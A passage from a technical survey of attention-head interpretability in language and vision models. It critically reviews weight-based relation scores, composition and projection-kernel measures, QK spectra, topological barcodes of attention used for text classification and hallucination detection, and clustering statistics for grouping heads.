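Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by their relation score and set their outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt, starting from the top. They stopped when accuracy reached zero, when no heads with a positive score remained, or at a fixed limit. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. They also tested the model on other relations with the top-ranked heads removed. For country to capital, the results were:

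| Model | Heads scoring 15% or more | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 60 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
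| Llama-3.1 70B | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |

Pythia 12B went from naming almost every capital to naming none, while its performance on other relations did not change. This is strong evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter for this task in particular. It is weaker evidence for the 15% threshold, because the experiment also removed many heads below that threshold in every model except GPT-2 xl.

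The random heads are a fairly weak control because they can come from any layer, whereas the heads MAPS finds are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The other relations are a better control because the same heads are removed, although Elhelo and Geva chose relations that shared few heads with the one they were testing.

Country to capital is also one of the cleanest cases, and some other relations gave less clear results. In Pythia 12B, removing 150 heads that turn adjectives into comparatives lowered accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.20, but it also lowered accuracy on other relations from 0.92 to 0.63. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads that match nouns to pronouns had no effect, and removing 133 country-to-language heads lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90. A head can therefore have the right OV circuit for a task even when the model can do the task without that head.

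### How many relations does one head carry?

Many heads pass the threshold for more than one relation. Of the heads that passed for at least one, 38% in GPT-2 xl implement relations from several of the four categories, compared with 29% in Phi-2, 20% in each Pythia model and 11% in each Llama model. All the Name Movers that Wang and colleagues identified also implement other relations. This agrees with other evidence that heads have several functions, so a single label per head would leave out much of what MAPS detects.

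Some of the overlap could come from how the score works. A head that only copies "big" will also promote tokens with similar embeddings, and "bigger" may well be among the top ten. The head would then count as a comparative head without doing anything specific to comparatives. Elhelo and Geva's random matrices don't rule this out, because a random matrix doesn't copy. Scoring a matrix that copies everything would be a better check.

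The two Llama models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights but have their own query and output weights. Heads in a group therefore extract the same information from each token and differ only in which tokens they attend to and how they write the result. Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads often implement the same relation, or that one promotes what another suppresses. Any method that clusters heads by their weights will tend to rediscover these groups, which are part of the model's design.

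Elhelo and Geva also found that the highest scores for several relations were similar across four models, which they take as support for the "universality hypothesis" that different networks learn similar features. Their full results are more mixed. The best country-to-capital head scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in GPT-2 xl, the Pythia models and Llama-3.1 70B, but only 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B. For the first letter of a word, the best head scores 0.32 in GPT-2 xl and 0.95 in Llama-3.1 70B. The larger $k$ for Llama also makes exact comparisons difficult.

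Within each model, the scores for a relation are spread over a wide range, instead of being high for a few heads and near zero for the rest. The number of heads in each group therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

### Finding functions that nobody listed

A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads do. Elhelo and Geva therefore also looked for the 30 tokens whose vectors each head's OV circuit amplifies by the largest factor. For each of these tokens, they collected the five tokens that the head promotes most. They gave these lists to GPT-4o and asked it to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another, in GPT-2 xl, links science fiction terms, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber".

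GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. These cases make up about 17% of the heads they checked, so the share of all heads with a recognisable pattern is probably closer to half.

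Fewer early heads had patterns, perhaps because they write information for later layers that doesn't correspond to any output token. MAPS would also miss a previous-token head whose only distinctive feature is where it attends, because $M$ leaves out the QK circuit. The OV circuit may not help predict the QK circuit, even though training adjusts them together. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that how strongly a head in GPT-2 small copies is unrelated to any of the QK measures tested.

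The weights-only approach doesn't require a vocabulary of tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to CLIP by splitting each head's OV circuit into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes in response. Each pair has a singular value that measures the strength of that response.

### Which heads feed which

MAPS examines one head at a time. Weights can also show whether a later head is able to read what an earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues introduced the Composition Score for this purpose. If head $a$ comes before head $b$, the score for $a$'s influence on $b$'s queries is

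$$CS=\frac{\|W_{OV}^{a}\,W_{QK}^{b}\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^{a}\|_F\,\|W_{QK}^{b}\|_F}$$

The product in the numerator is large if $a$ writes along directions that $b$'s queries use. The score runs from 0 to 1. Transposing $W_{QK}^b$ gives the score for keys, and replacing it with $W_{OV}^b$ gives the score for values.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira object that a few strong directions can dominate this score, so they compare subspaces instead. In GPT-2 small, a head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from their own 64-dimensional subspace.

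Principal angles measure how well two subspaces line up. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. One then sets that pair of directions aside, finds the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to them, and repeats until none are left. The Projection Kernel adds up the squared cosines of the $m$ angles:

$$PK=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i$$

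Suppose one head writes along directions 1, 2 and 3 of a perpendicular set in the residual stream, and another reads from directions 2, 3 and 4. The angles between the two subspaces are 0°, 0° and 90°, so the Projection Kernel is 2, the number of shared dimensions. For real heads in GPT-2 small, it can range from 0 to 64. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces would score about $64^2/768$, or 5.3.

A small example shows how much the two scores can disagree. Suppose that an earlier head writes along direction 1 with strength 10 and direction 2 with strength 1. Two later heads read as follows:

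| Later head | Reads with strength 10 | Reads with strength 1 | Composition Score | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | direction 1 | direction 3 | 0.99 | 1 |
| **Q** | direction 2 | direction 1 | 0.14 | 2 |

P shares only one direction with the earlier head, but it is the strongest direction for both. Q shares both directions, but reads weakly from the one the earlier head writes to strongly. The Composition Score better indicates how much signal gets through, at least if all input directions are equally common, while the Projection Kernel better indicates how much the two subspaces overlap. Neither accounts for which directions real text uses.

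Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two scores had rank correlations of 0.89 for queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations were −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair that qualifies on one score can be well below the cutoff on the other. The drop still matters because researchers usually diagram only the strongest links.

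### Testing the links on known heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the scores on 36 heads in GPT-2 small. They labelled these heads using Wang and colleagues' classes and additional tests for previous-token and induction heads. They then ranked all pairs by each score and measured how concentrated the labelled heads were near the top. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking would get about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

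| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition Score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| CKA on the weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |

The Projection Kernel does best for queries and keys. The Composition Score is no better than chance for queries and values. However, the test only measures whether the heads in high-scoring pairs have labels, so a link between two unrelated labelled heads would count as a success.

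The individual links are more informative. The 20 strongest Projection Kernel links for queries include one from an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover, as in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The strongest links for keys include several from previous-token heads to induction heads. But the top 30 leave out some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of an S-Inhibition head.

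The Composition Score works much better for ranking the earlier heads that might feed one particular later head. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* used a similar overlap between an earlier head's OV circuit and an induction head's QK circuit to rank every earlier head as a possible source for the induction head's keys. For all three induction heads tested in GPT-2 small, the same well-known previous-token head ranked first out of 60 or 72 candidates. In Pythia-410M, one previous-token head ranked first for all three induction heads, out of 128 to 176 candidates. This may work better than ranking all pairs together because fixing the later head avoids comparing scores between heads with very different weights.

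A high score from one head's output to another's query, key or value means that the first head may feed the second, not that the two are alike. An induction head does a different job from the previous-token head that feeds it, and two Name Movers do the same job although neither feeds the other. Clustering heads by these scores would tend to group them into circuits (sets of heads that work together) rather than types.

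Finding similar heads requires comparing weights of the same kind, such as queries with queries or outputs with outputs. Yamagiwa and colleagues also did this, testing whether pairs from the same class overlapped more than other pairs. With the Projection Kernel, a same-class pair outranked another pair about 81% of the time on average. But same-class pairs are so rare (only 15 of the 10,296 pairs were pairs of induction heads) that most of the highest-ranked pairs were from different classes or had no class. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.047, against 0.013 for the Composition Score. Subspace overlap is therefore related to a head's class but is far too imprecise to assign heads to classes. Squaring the cosines also removes the sign, so a head that copies and one that writes the exact negative have identical output subspaces.

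The Projection Kernel can still help researchers choose which heads to examine. Head L4H7 in GPT-2 small had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined its attention patterns and found that each position mostly attends to itself. They had to run the model to learn this. It remains unclear what the head adds to the information that the residual stream already carries forward.

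### Grouping heads by the spectrum of the QK circuit

The singular values of the QK circuit, also called its spectrum, measure how strongly the circuit matches each of up to $d_h$ query directions with a corresponding key direction. If a few singular values are large, the head's attention depends mainly on a few specific matches, whereas if many are similar, no match dominates.

Computing the spectrum directly would be expensive. In Llama-3.1 405B, each head's $W_{QK}$ is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix with about 268 million entries. But $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have only 128 columns each, so one can factor them separately, as $W_Q=U_Q\Sigma_QV_Q^\top$ and $W_K=U_K\Sigma_KV_K^\top$, and write

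$$W_QW_K^\top=U_Q\,(\Sigma_QV_Q^\top V_K\Sigma_K)\,U_K^\top$$

The matrices $U_Q$ and $U_K$ change directions without stretching anything, so the 128 × 128 matrix in brackets has the same nonzero singular values as the full matrix.

An exploratory analysis of Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models used these spectra to cluster heads. It squared each head's singular values, divided them by their average, sorted them into a histogram with 24 bins, and applied k-means to the histograms. The average histogram of each cluster closely followed a gamma distribution,

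$$p(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\lambda/\theta}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the shape and $\theta$ the scale. The groups are weak evidence of distinct types, though. The analysis used six clusters because they were convenient to display, and it included no test of whether the heads in a cluster do similar things. A good fit to a cluster's average also doesn't mean that each head in it follows the same curve.

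One of the two parameters also nearly determines the other. A gamma distribution has a mean of $\alpha\theta$, and dividing by the average sets the mean to 1, so $\theta$ has to be close to $1/\alpha$. The fitted clusters therefore differ along a single scale, from spectra with a few large values (low $\alpha$) to more even ones (high $\alpha$). Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, describes the same difference because it is $6/\alpha$ for a gamma distribution (12 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 3 for $\alpha=2$).

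Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, supply the missing functional test for a similar measure. They summarise each spectrum by its effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of $W_{QK}$ divided by the sum of them all. It is close to 1 if one direction dominates and reaches 128 if all 128 directions are equally strong. Yang and colleagues also use a small matrix in place of the full one. For Qwen2.5-7B, this takes about $5.9\times10^7$ operations instead of $4.6\times10^{10}$. (The paper swaps the 5.9 and the 4.6.)

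Yang and colleagues call heads with a low effective rank retrieval heads and those with a high one streaming heads, which mainly attend to the start of the text and to recent tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a lower effective rank tended to attend further back. To test whether the distinction matters, they hid a passkey in a text of 32,000 tokens and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find it, while restricting more and more heads to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. Restricting the heads with the highest effective rank had little effect, but when they started with the lowest, the model quickly lost the ability to find the passkey. Restricting randomly chosen heads had an effect between the two.

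This shows that the spectrum predicts which heads need access to distant text. Yang and colleagues rank the heads within each layer and label a fixed share, often half, as retrieval heads whatever the distribution looks like, so the result doesn't show that there are two kinds of head. They also use the term for a much larger group than Wu and colleagues do, since only a few per cent of heads passed Wu and colleagues' test for retrieval heads.

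### What one head's QK circuit leaves out

Most recent models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. The QK circuit for two tokens at distance $\tau$ is then $W_QR_\tau W_K^\top$, where $R_\tau$ is a rotation, so a head has a slightly different QK circuit for each distance. Yang and colleagues leave the rotation out of their main method but report that including it gives a very similar ranking of heads.

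The rotation may help to find induction heads, which have to match tokens at any distance. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes a number $\rho$ that is low when a head's matching depends little on the rotation. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, $\rho$ had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with the induction score. The ten strongest induction heads always had a $\rho$ in the lowest 7% to 30%, depending on the model. Many other heads also have a low $\rho$, so $\rho$ can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them.

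*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* examines whether the QK circuit is symmetric, meaning that it gives two vectors the same score if they swap roles as query and key. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads tend to be symmetric, as expected of heads that match identical tokens, while previous-token heads are directional. The pattern also appears in Pythia and, more weakly, in Llama.

The paper preregistered the prediction that induction heads would be directional too, since they read from the token after a match. Instead, they looked like heads that match content. This is probably because a previous-token head has already handled direction by marking the token after an earlier "John", as in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The induction head then only has to match "John" with "John". Its QK circuit can therefore look much like a duplicate-token head's, and the difference lies in what an earlier head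 has written.

A single function can also be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, so that each input needs as few pieces as possible. No query or key piece was confined to one head. The model has an obvious previous-token head, L1H1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. But one query piece and one key piece produce attention to recent tokens in most heads of that layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it.

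The heads involved mostly read from different subspaces, so together they may carry more information about recent tokens than a single head could. "Previous-token head" is then a label for the strongest head in a shared computation. However, Bushnaq and colleagues studied only one small model, and their method may favour this result. It searches for the fewest pieces that explain each output, and could therefore combine similar computations in neighbouring heads into one piece.

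## What do topological summaries of attention add?

Topology is the study of how things connect, regardless of their exact distances and angles. Several teams have used it to reduce an attention pattern to a summary of how its tokens join into clusters and loops. They have mostly used these summaries to classify texts, for example by whether a person or a machine wrote them. Researchers grouped heads by such summaries in only one of the studies below, and those groups of heads have no known function.

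### From an attention pattern to a barcode

The main tool is persistent homology, which treats each token as a point and each attention weight as a link between two points. When two tokens attend to each other, as they can in BERT, researchers usually keep the larger of the two weights. They then lower a threshold from 1, where there are no links, to 0, so that links appear from strongest to weakest. They record when separate groups of tokens merge and when a new link closes a loop.

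Suppose a head processes "The cat sat down". The token "cat" gives 0.8 of its attention to "The", "sat" gives 0.6 to "cat", and "down" gives 0.5 to "sat" and 0.3 to "The". Each token gives the rest of its attention to itself, which doesn't count as a link.

| Threshold | New link | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | none | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | cat–The | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | sat–cat | 2 | 0 |
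| 0.5 | down–sat | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | down–The | 1 | 1 |

A component is a group of connected tokens. The numbers of components and loops at a given threshold are the first two Betti numbers, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. With $n$ tokens and $e$ links, $\beta_1=e-n+\beta_0$, so $\beta_1=4-4+1=1$ in the last row.

A barcode draws the same history as a set of bars. Its axis is usually the distance $1-w$, where $w$ is the attention weight, so strong links are short. Every component starts at distance 0, and one of them ends at each merger:

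```
distance     0       0.2     0.4 0.5     0.7         1
component 1  ========
component 2  ================
component 3  ====================
component 4  ========================================>
loop                                     =============
```

The fourth component never ends, and researchers usually ignore it. In some versions of the method, a loop ends when more links divide it into triangles. In others, loops never end, so researchers cut their bars off at 1.

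The component bars depend only on the links that merged two groups. These links form the maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects all the tokens without a loop. The average component bar is therefore 1 minus the average weight in this tree, or $1-(0.8+0.6+0.5)/3\approx0.37$ in the example.

### Chains and stars

A previous-token head and a first-token head can have identical barcodes on the same sentence. Suppose each head puts 0.9 of a token's attention on its target and the other 0.1 on the token itself. The links of the previous-token head form a chain (The–cat–sat–down), and those of the first-token head form a star around "The". Both heads have three links of 0.9 and no loops, so both have three component bars of length 0.1.

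*Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) shows both shapes in BERT. On the sentence "There is snowing today", a head that attends to the next token forms a chain at a threshold of 0.1, and a head that attends to the separator forms a star at 0.5. The two heads' barcodes do differ, because the star has stronger links and the next-token head's weaker links close a loop at a threshold of 0.05.

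A token's degree, the number of links it has, distinguishes the chain from the star. In sentence order, the degrees are 1, 2, 2, 1 for the chain and 3, 1, 1, 1 for the star. This is one reason to add ordinary graph features to barcodes, but not every graph feature helps. The average degree is 1.5 for both shapes, and they have the same number of links, components and loops at every threshold.

Comparing the links with a template is more direct. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, keep the links above a threshold and measure their distance from a typical pattern, such as attention to the previous token. If $E$ is the set of links in the head's graph and $E'$ the set in the template, the distance is

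$$d=\sqrt{\frac{|E\,\triangle\,E'|}{|E|+|E'|}}$$

where $E\,\triangle\,E'$ contains the links that are in only one of the two. The chain has distance 0 from a previous-token template. It shares one of its three links with a first-token template, so its distance from that one is $\sqrt{4/6}$, or 0.82. These distances separate the heads, but they require researchers to choose the patterns in advance, as behavioural scores do.

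Component bars can also reduce to a simpler statistic. This happens in a model that reads from left to right when every token after the first gives more than half its attention to one earlier token. Those links connect all the tokens without a loop, and every other link is weaker, so they form the maximum spanning tree. The average bar length is then exactly 1 minus the average of those tokens' largest weights, and this average weight is essentially what Voita and colleagues call a head's confidence. If the earlier token is always the first one, the component bars record only the weights on the first token.

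### Classifying texts

To detect machine-generated text, Kushnareva and colleagues ran BERT on human-written and generated texts, cut to 128 tokens. They computed features for every head and trained a simple classifier on each set of features. Half the texts were human-written, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Web pages | Product reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 68.1% | 54.2% | 56.9% |
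| Betti numbers and graph counts | 86.9% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Barcode features | 84.2% | 60.3% | 61.5% |
| Distances to templates | 85.4% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| All three sets of attention features | 87.7% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| BERT trained for the task | 88.7% | 60.1% | 62.9% |

The distances to templates involve no persistent homology, yet they did slightly better than the barcode features on all three datasets. A single barcode feature, the total length of the component bars, gave 82% accuracy on web pages. The bars tended to be shorter for human text, meaning that attention was more concentrated on the links of the spanning tree. When classifiers trained to detect text from a small GPT-2 model were tested on text from larger ones, the classifier based on graph counts lost the least accuracy.

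Snopov and Golubinsky (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps*, used similar barcode features to find insecure code. Their best classifier was right 65% of the time, compared with 45% for a language model for code before it was trained for the task and 72% after.

Cherniavskii and colleagues tested individual heads on 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". For each head, they predicted that the sentence with the shorter average component bar was the acceptable one. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, the best single head was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 74.3% for a majority vote of all 144 heads. A selected group of heads reached 87.8%, close to the human score of 88.6%. The usual method, which compares the probabilities that RoBERTa gives to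 the two sentences, reached 85.4%, but it doesn't need the labelled pairs that Cherniavskii and colleagues used to select the heads.

They also found the best head for each of 12 grammatical phenomena. In BERT, one head in layer 8 was best for three of them, including subject–verb agreement, and one in layer 7 was best for two others. This method labels heads by what their barcodes can predict, and one head can have several labels. A high score means that the head's attention tends to be more concentrated when a sentence is acceptable, but not that BERT relies on the head to judge grammar.

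### A map of BERT's heads

Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, came closest to classifying heads. They compared the barcodes of BERT's 144 heads using the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the bars of two barcodes to minimise their total difference. A bar with no good partner can pair with a bar of length zero. They used UMAP to map the heads for each sentence and coloured each head by its class in Kovaleva and colleagues' scheme, such as vertical or diagonal.

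No class occupied a clear region of the maps. This is unsurprising, because a diagonal pattern is a chain, a vertical pattern is a star, and the Wasserstein distance between their component barcodes is 0 when the patterns are equally strong. The maps based on loops tended to separate vertical patterns from heterogeneous ones, though.

The maps also contained clusters that recurred across sentences. On the first of three example sentences, Perez and Reinauer circled a cluster of 23 heads. The cluster they circled on the second had 30 heads and included 20 of those 23, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The cluster on the third had 59 heads and included all 23, compared with about 9 expected by chance. They saw the same pattern on many other sentences and concluded that heads specialise.

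The overlap is good evidence that a head's barcode is fairly stable across sentences, but weaker evidence that the heads in the cluster share a function. Heads that always spread their attention widely would also recur as a group, even if their functions differed. Perez and Reinauer compared the barcodes inside and outside the cluster and could not find what its members had in common.

They also tested how many heads a text classifier needs. Their classifier received the barcodes of BERT's heads as small images and judged whether sentences were grammatical. Always answering "grammatical" would have been right 70% of the time. They ranked the heads by how strongly their images influenced the classifier and retrained it on fewer and fewer of them:

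| Heads used | 144 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 79.4% |

All 144 of BERT's heads were still running when the classifier received only two, and those two depended on the output of earlier heads, so the result doesn't show that BERT could work with two heads. The top heads weren't necessary for the classifier, since one that received all the others did about as well. The ranking of heads also changed from task to task.

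The three best heads attended almost entirely to the separator. Perez and Reinauer suggest that this attention carries useful information, whereas Clark and colleagues interpreted it as a way for a head to do nothing. Both could be right if a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply, because the strength of that attention would then indicate whether the sentence contained anything for the head to act on.

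### Heads that reveal hallucinations

Recent topological work on large language models has focused on hallucinations, which are answers that are false or that the source text doesn't support. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) studied five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that answered questions about a text or summarised it. For each head, they treat the prompt tokens as already connected. They then add up the component bars needed to attach every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, and divide by the length of the answer. A high score means the answer is only weakly linked to the prompt.

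They used about 100 labelled answers to find the heads whose scores rose most for hallucinations, and averaged the scores of at most ten of them. The same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B stood out on three datasets. Many of the selected heads were among their model's 25 strongest induction heads (also called copying heads). During hallucinations, the selected heads often attended strongly to the first token, as induction heads do when they find no match. Attention to the first token also counts as a link, because that token belongs to the prompt. The score can rise only if the links in a hallucinated answer are weaker overall than those in a supported one.

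Bazarova and colleagues then skipped the selection and used each model's four strongest copying heads, which they could find without labelled answers. The results below are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CoQA and MS MARCO are question-answering datasets.

| Heads used | Llama-2-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
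| Selected with labelled answers | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Four strongest copying heads | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

In Llama-2-7B, the topological selection added very little to a type of head that researchers already knew. It helped more in Mistral-7B.

They also compared their score with simpler features by training a classifier on each feature from all heads:

| Feature | Llama-2-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO |
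|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from answer to prompt | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Standard barcode and graph features | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Attention entropy | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| First-token attention | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The new score did best everywhere, but standard topological features scored below plain entropy in Mistral-7B. Much of the new score's advantage seems to come from separating the prompt from the answer. When Bazarova and colleagues used the spanning tree of the whole text instead, the AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 in one model and 0.60 in the other. Separating the two isn't enough, though, since a simpler measure of how much attention goes to the prompt scored only 0.76 on CoQA in Llama-2-7B.

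The natural baseline is the average of each answer token's largest attention weight. Whenever every answer token gives more than half its attention to one earlier token, the topological score equals 1 minus this average. Bazarova and colleagues don't compare their method with this baseline, so it is unclear whether the method needs topology.

*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) averages all the heads in a layer before computing anything, so it can't single out individual heads. It follows loops from each layer to the next using zigzag persistence, which allows links to disappear as well as appear. On Llama-2-7B, its best version had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a simple attention score. Part of this gap may come from training its classifier on labelled answers, which the simple score doesn't require.

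### Heads as points

In the studies above, the points are tokens, and each barcode describes one head or layer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, instead treat each head as a point. They represent a head's attention pattern on a response as a list of numbers and compute the distances between these lists for all heads in the last 15 layers. Groups of heads merge as the distance threshold rises, and the component bars show the distances at which they merge.

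This procedure is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest members. Stopping it at a chosen distance would produce clusters of heads. Mason and Anand report only the total length of the bars, which they call fragmentation, and the average lifetime of the loops:

| Type of question | Fragmentation | Loop lifetime |
|---|---|---|
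| Common facts | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| True but implausible facts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Plausible fabrications | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Obvious fabrications | 12.4 | 0.3 |

The heads' patterns are much further apart when the question is about something invented. Answer length might explain part of the difference. Each extra token adds a row to every pattern, which can only increase the distance between two heads, and Mason and Anand note that fabricated answers tend to be longer. They describe the analysis as "not load-bearing" for their main argument. They don't list which heads merged, or test whether the same heads merge on different questions.

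## Do heads fall into distinct kinds?

A classification works best when heads in the same group are alike, the groups differ clearly from each other, and each head belongs to only one group. Attention heads may not meet these conditions. Researchers have found evidence that heads vary continuously, which would make any boundary between groups arbitrary, and that some heads do several unrelated jobs.

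### Silhouettes and null models

The silhouette score is a common measure of how well clusters are separated. For head $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other heads in its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

A score near 1 means the head is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A score of 0 means it is on the boundary between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. The score for the whole clustering is the average over heads.

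A common rule of thumb counts a silhouette score above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of clusters, but evenly spaced heads can also score above 0.5. Suppose six heads have signatures of 1, 2, 3, 14, 15 and 16. Splitting them in the middle gives a silhouette of 0.90. If the signatures are instead 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no gap, the same split still scores 0.51. For a large number of heads spread evenly along a line, it scores about 0.63.

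Clustering algorithms can divide heads into groups even when the heads don't fall into distinct kinds. K-means always finds clusters, because splitting any cloud of points in two brings the points closer to a centre. Spectral clustering, which cuts a network of similarities where the links are weak, also returns as many clusters as the user asks for. Even HDBSCAN can report false clusters, because random samples contain dense patches by chance.

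Low silhouettes are ambiguous too. Signatures often contain thousands of numbers, and noise in all of them makes all heads roughly equally far apart. If heads in the same group were always 10 apart and heads in different groups 11 apart, the groups would be perfectly distinct, but every silhouette would be only 1/11, or about 0.09.

Interpreting a silhouette therefore requires a null model, a set of artificial heads that resemble the real ones but have no groups. These can be drawn from a single normal distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real signatures, then clustered in the same way, with the whole process repeated many times. The real silhouette is evidence of groups only if it is higher than nearly all the artificial ones. Shuffling each measurement separately among the heads would be simpler, but it would destroy the correlations and turn a long, thin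 cloud of points into a round one. Splitting a long cloud in two gives a higher silhouette than splitting a round one, even when neither has a gap, so the real heads could score higher than the shuffled ones without forming groups.

### Comparing two groupings

The adjusted Rand index measures whether two groupings of the same heads agree. Let $N$ be the number of pairs of heads, $A$ and $B$ the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together, and $S$ the number of pairs that both put together. Then

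$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{\frac{A+B}{2}-AB/N}$$

The term $AB/N$ is the average value of $S$ if one assigns heads at random to groups of the same sizes.

Take six heads grouped as {1,2,3},{4,5,6} and as {1,2,4},{3,5,6}. The groupings look similar, because only heads 3 and 4 have swapped places. Six heads form 15 pairs, and each grouping puts 6 of them together. But only two pairs, 1–2 and 5–6, are together in both, whereas chance would give an average of $6\times6/15=2.4$. The index is

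$$\frac{2-2.4}{6-2.4}\approx-0.11$$

which is slightly worse than chance.

A single swap lowers the index this much because there are so few heads. Six heads can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, and nine of these differ from {1,2,3},{4,5,6} by one swap. Those nine score −0.11 and the identical grouping scores 1, so the average over all ten is 0. A swap matters much less with more heads. If GPT-2 small's 144 heads were split into two groups of 72, swapping one pair between the groups would give an index of 0.94.

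A high index shows that a grouping is repeatable, but not that its groups are distinct. Dividing people at the median height would give nearly the same "tall" and "short" groups every time someone measured them. Likewise, Guan and colleagues' clusters were stable on random halves of their data, but this doesn't show that there are gaps between them.

### Weak clusters in a vision model

Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, clustered the heads in two sizes of DINOv2, an image model. DINOv2 cuts each image into patches and adds a summary token that can read from all of them. For each image, they recorded each head's largest attention weight from the summary token to any single patch. Using 50,000 ImageNet images gave each head a signature of 50,000 numbers. They computed the correlations between these signatures and applied spectral clustering, then repeated this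 with 10,000 images from another dataset, CIFAR-100.

The table below covers clusterings with 2 to 10 clusters. The Davies–Bouldin index, another check, compares the spread within clusters with the distance between their centres.

| Model | Images | Range of silhouettes | Best number of clusters by silhouette | Best number by Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (72 heads) | ImageNet | 0.115–0.140 | 8 | 2 |
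| Small (72 heads) | CIFAR-100 | 0.071–0.103 | 7 or 8 | 9 |
| Base (144 heads) | ImageNet | 0.067–0.082 | 2 | 2 |
| Base (144 heads) | CIFAR-100 | 0.073–0.109 | 9 | 2 |

All the silhouette scores are between 0.07 and 0.14, and no number of clusters scores clearly better than the others. Książek and colleagues interpret the clusters as "tendencies of the heads rather than sharp and concise groups". They report no null model, so it is unclear whether the clusters are any better separated than clusters found in a continuous cloud of points.

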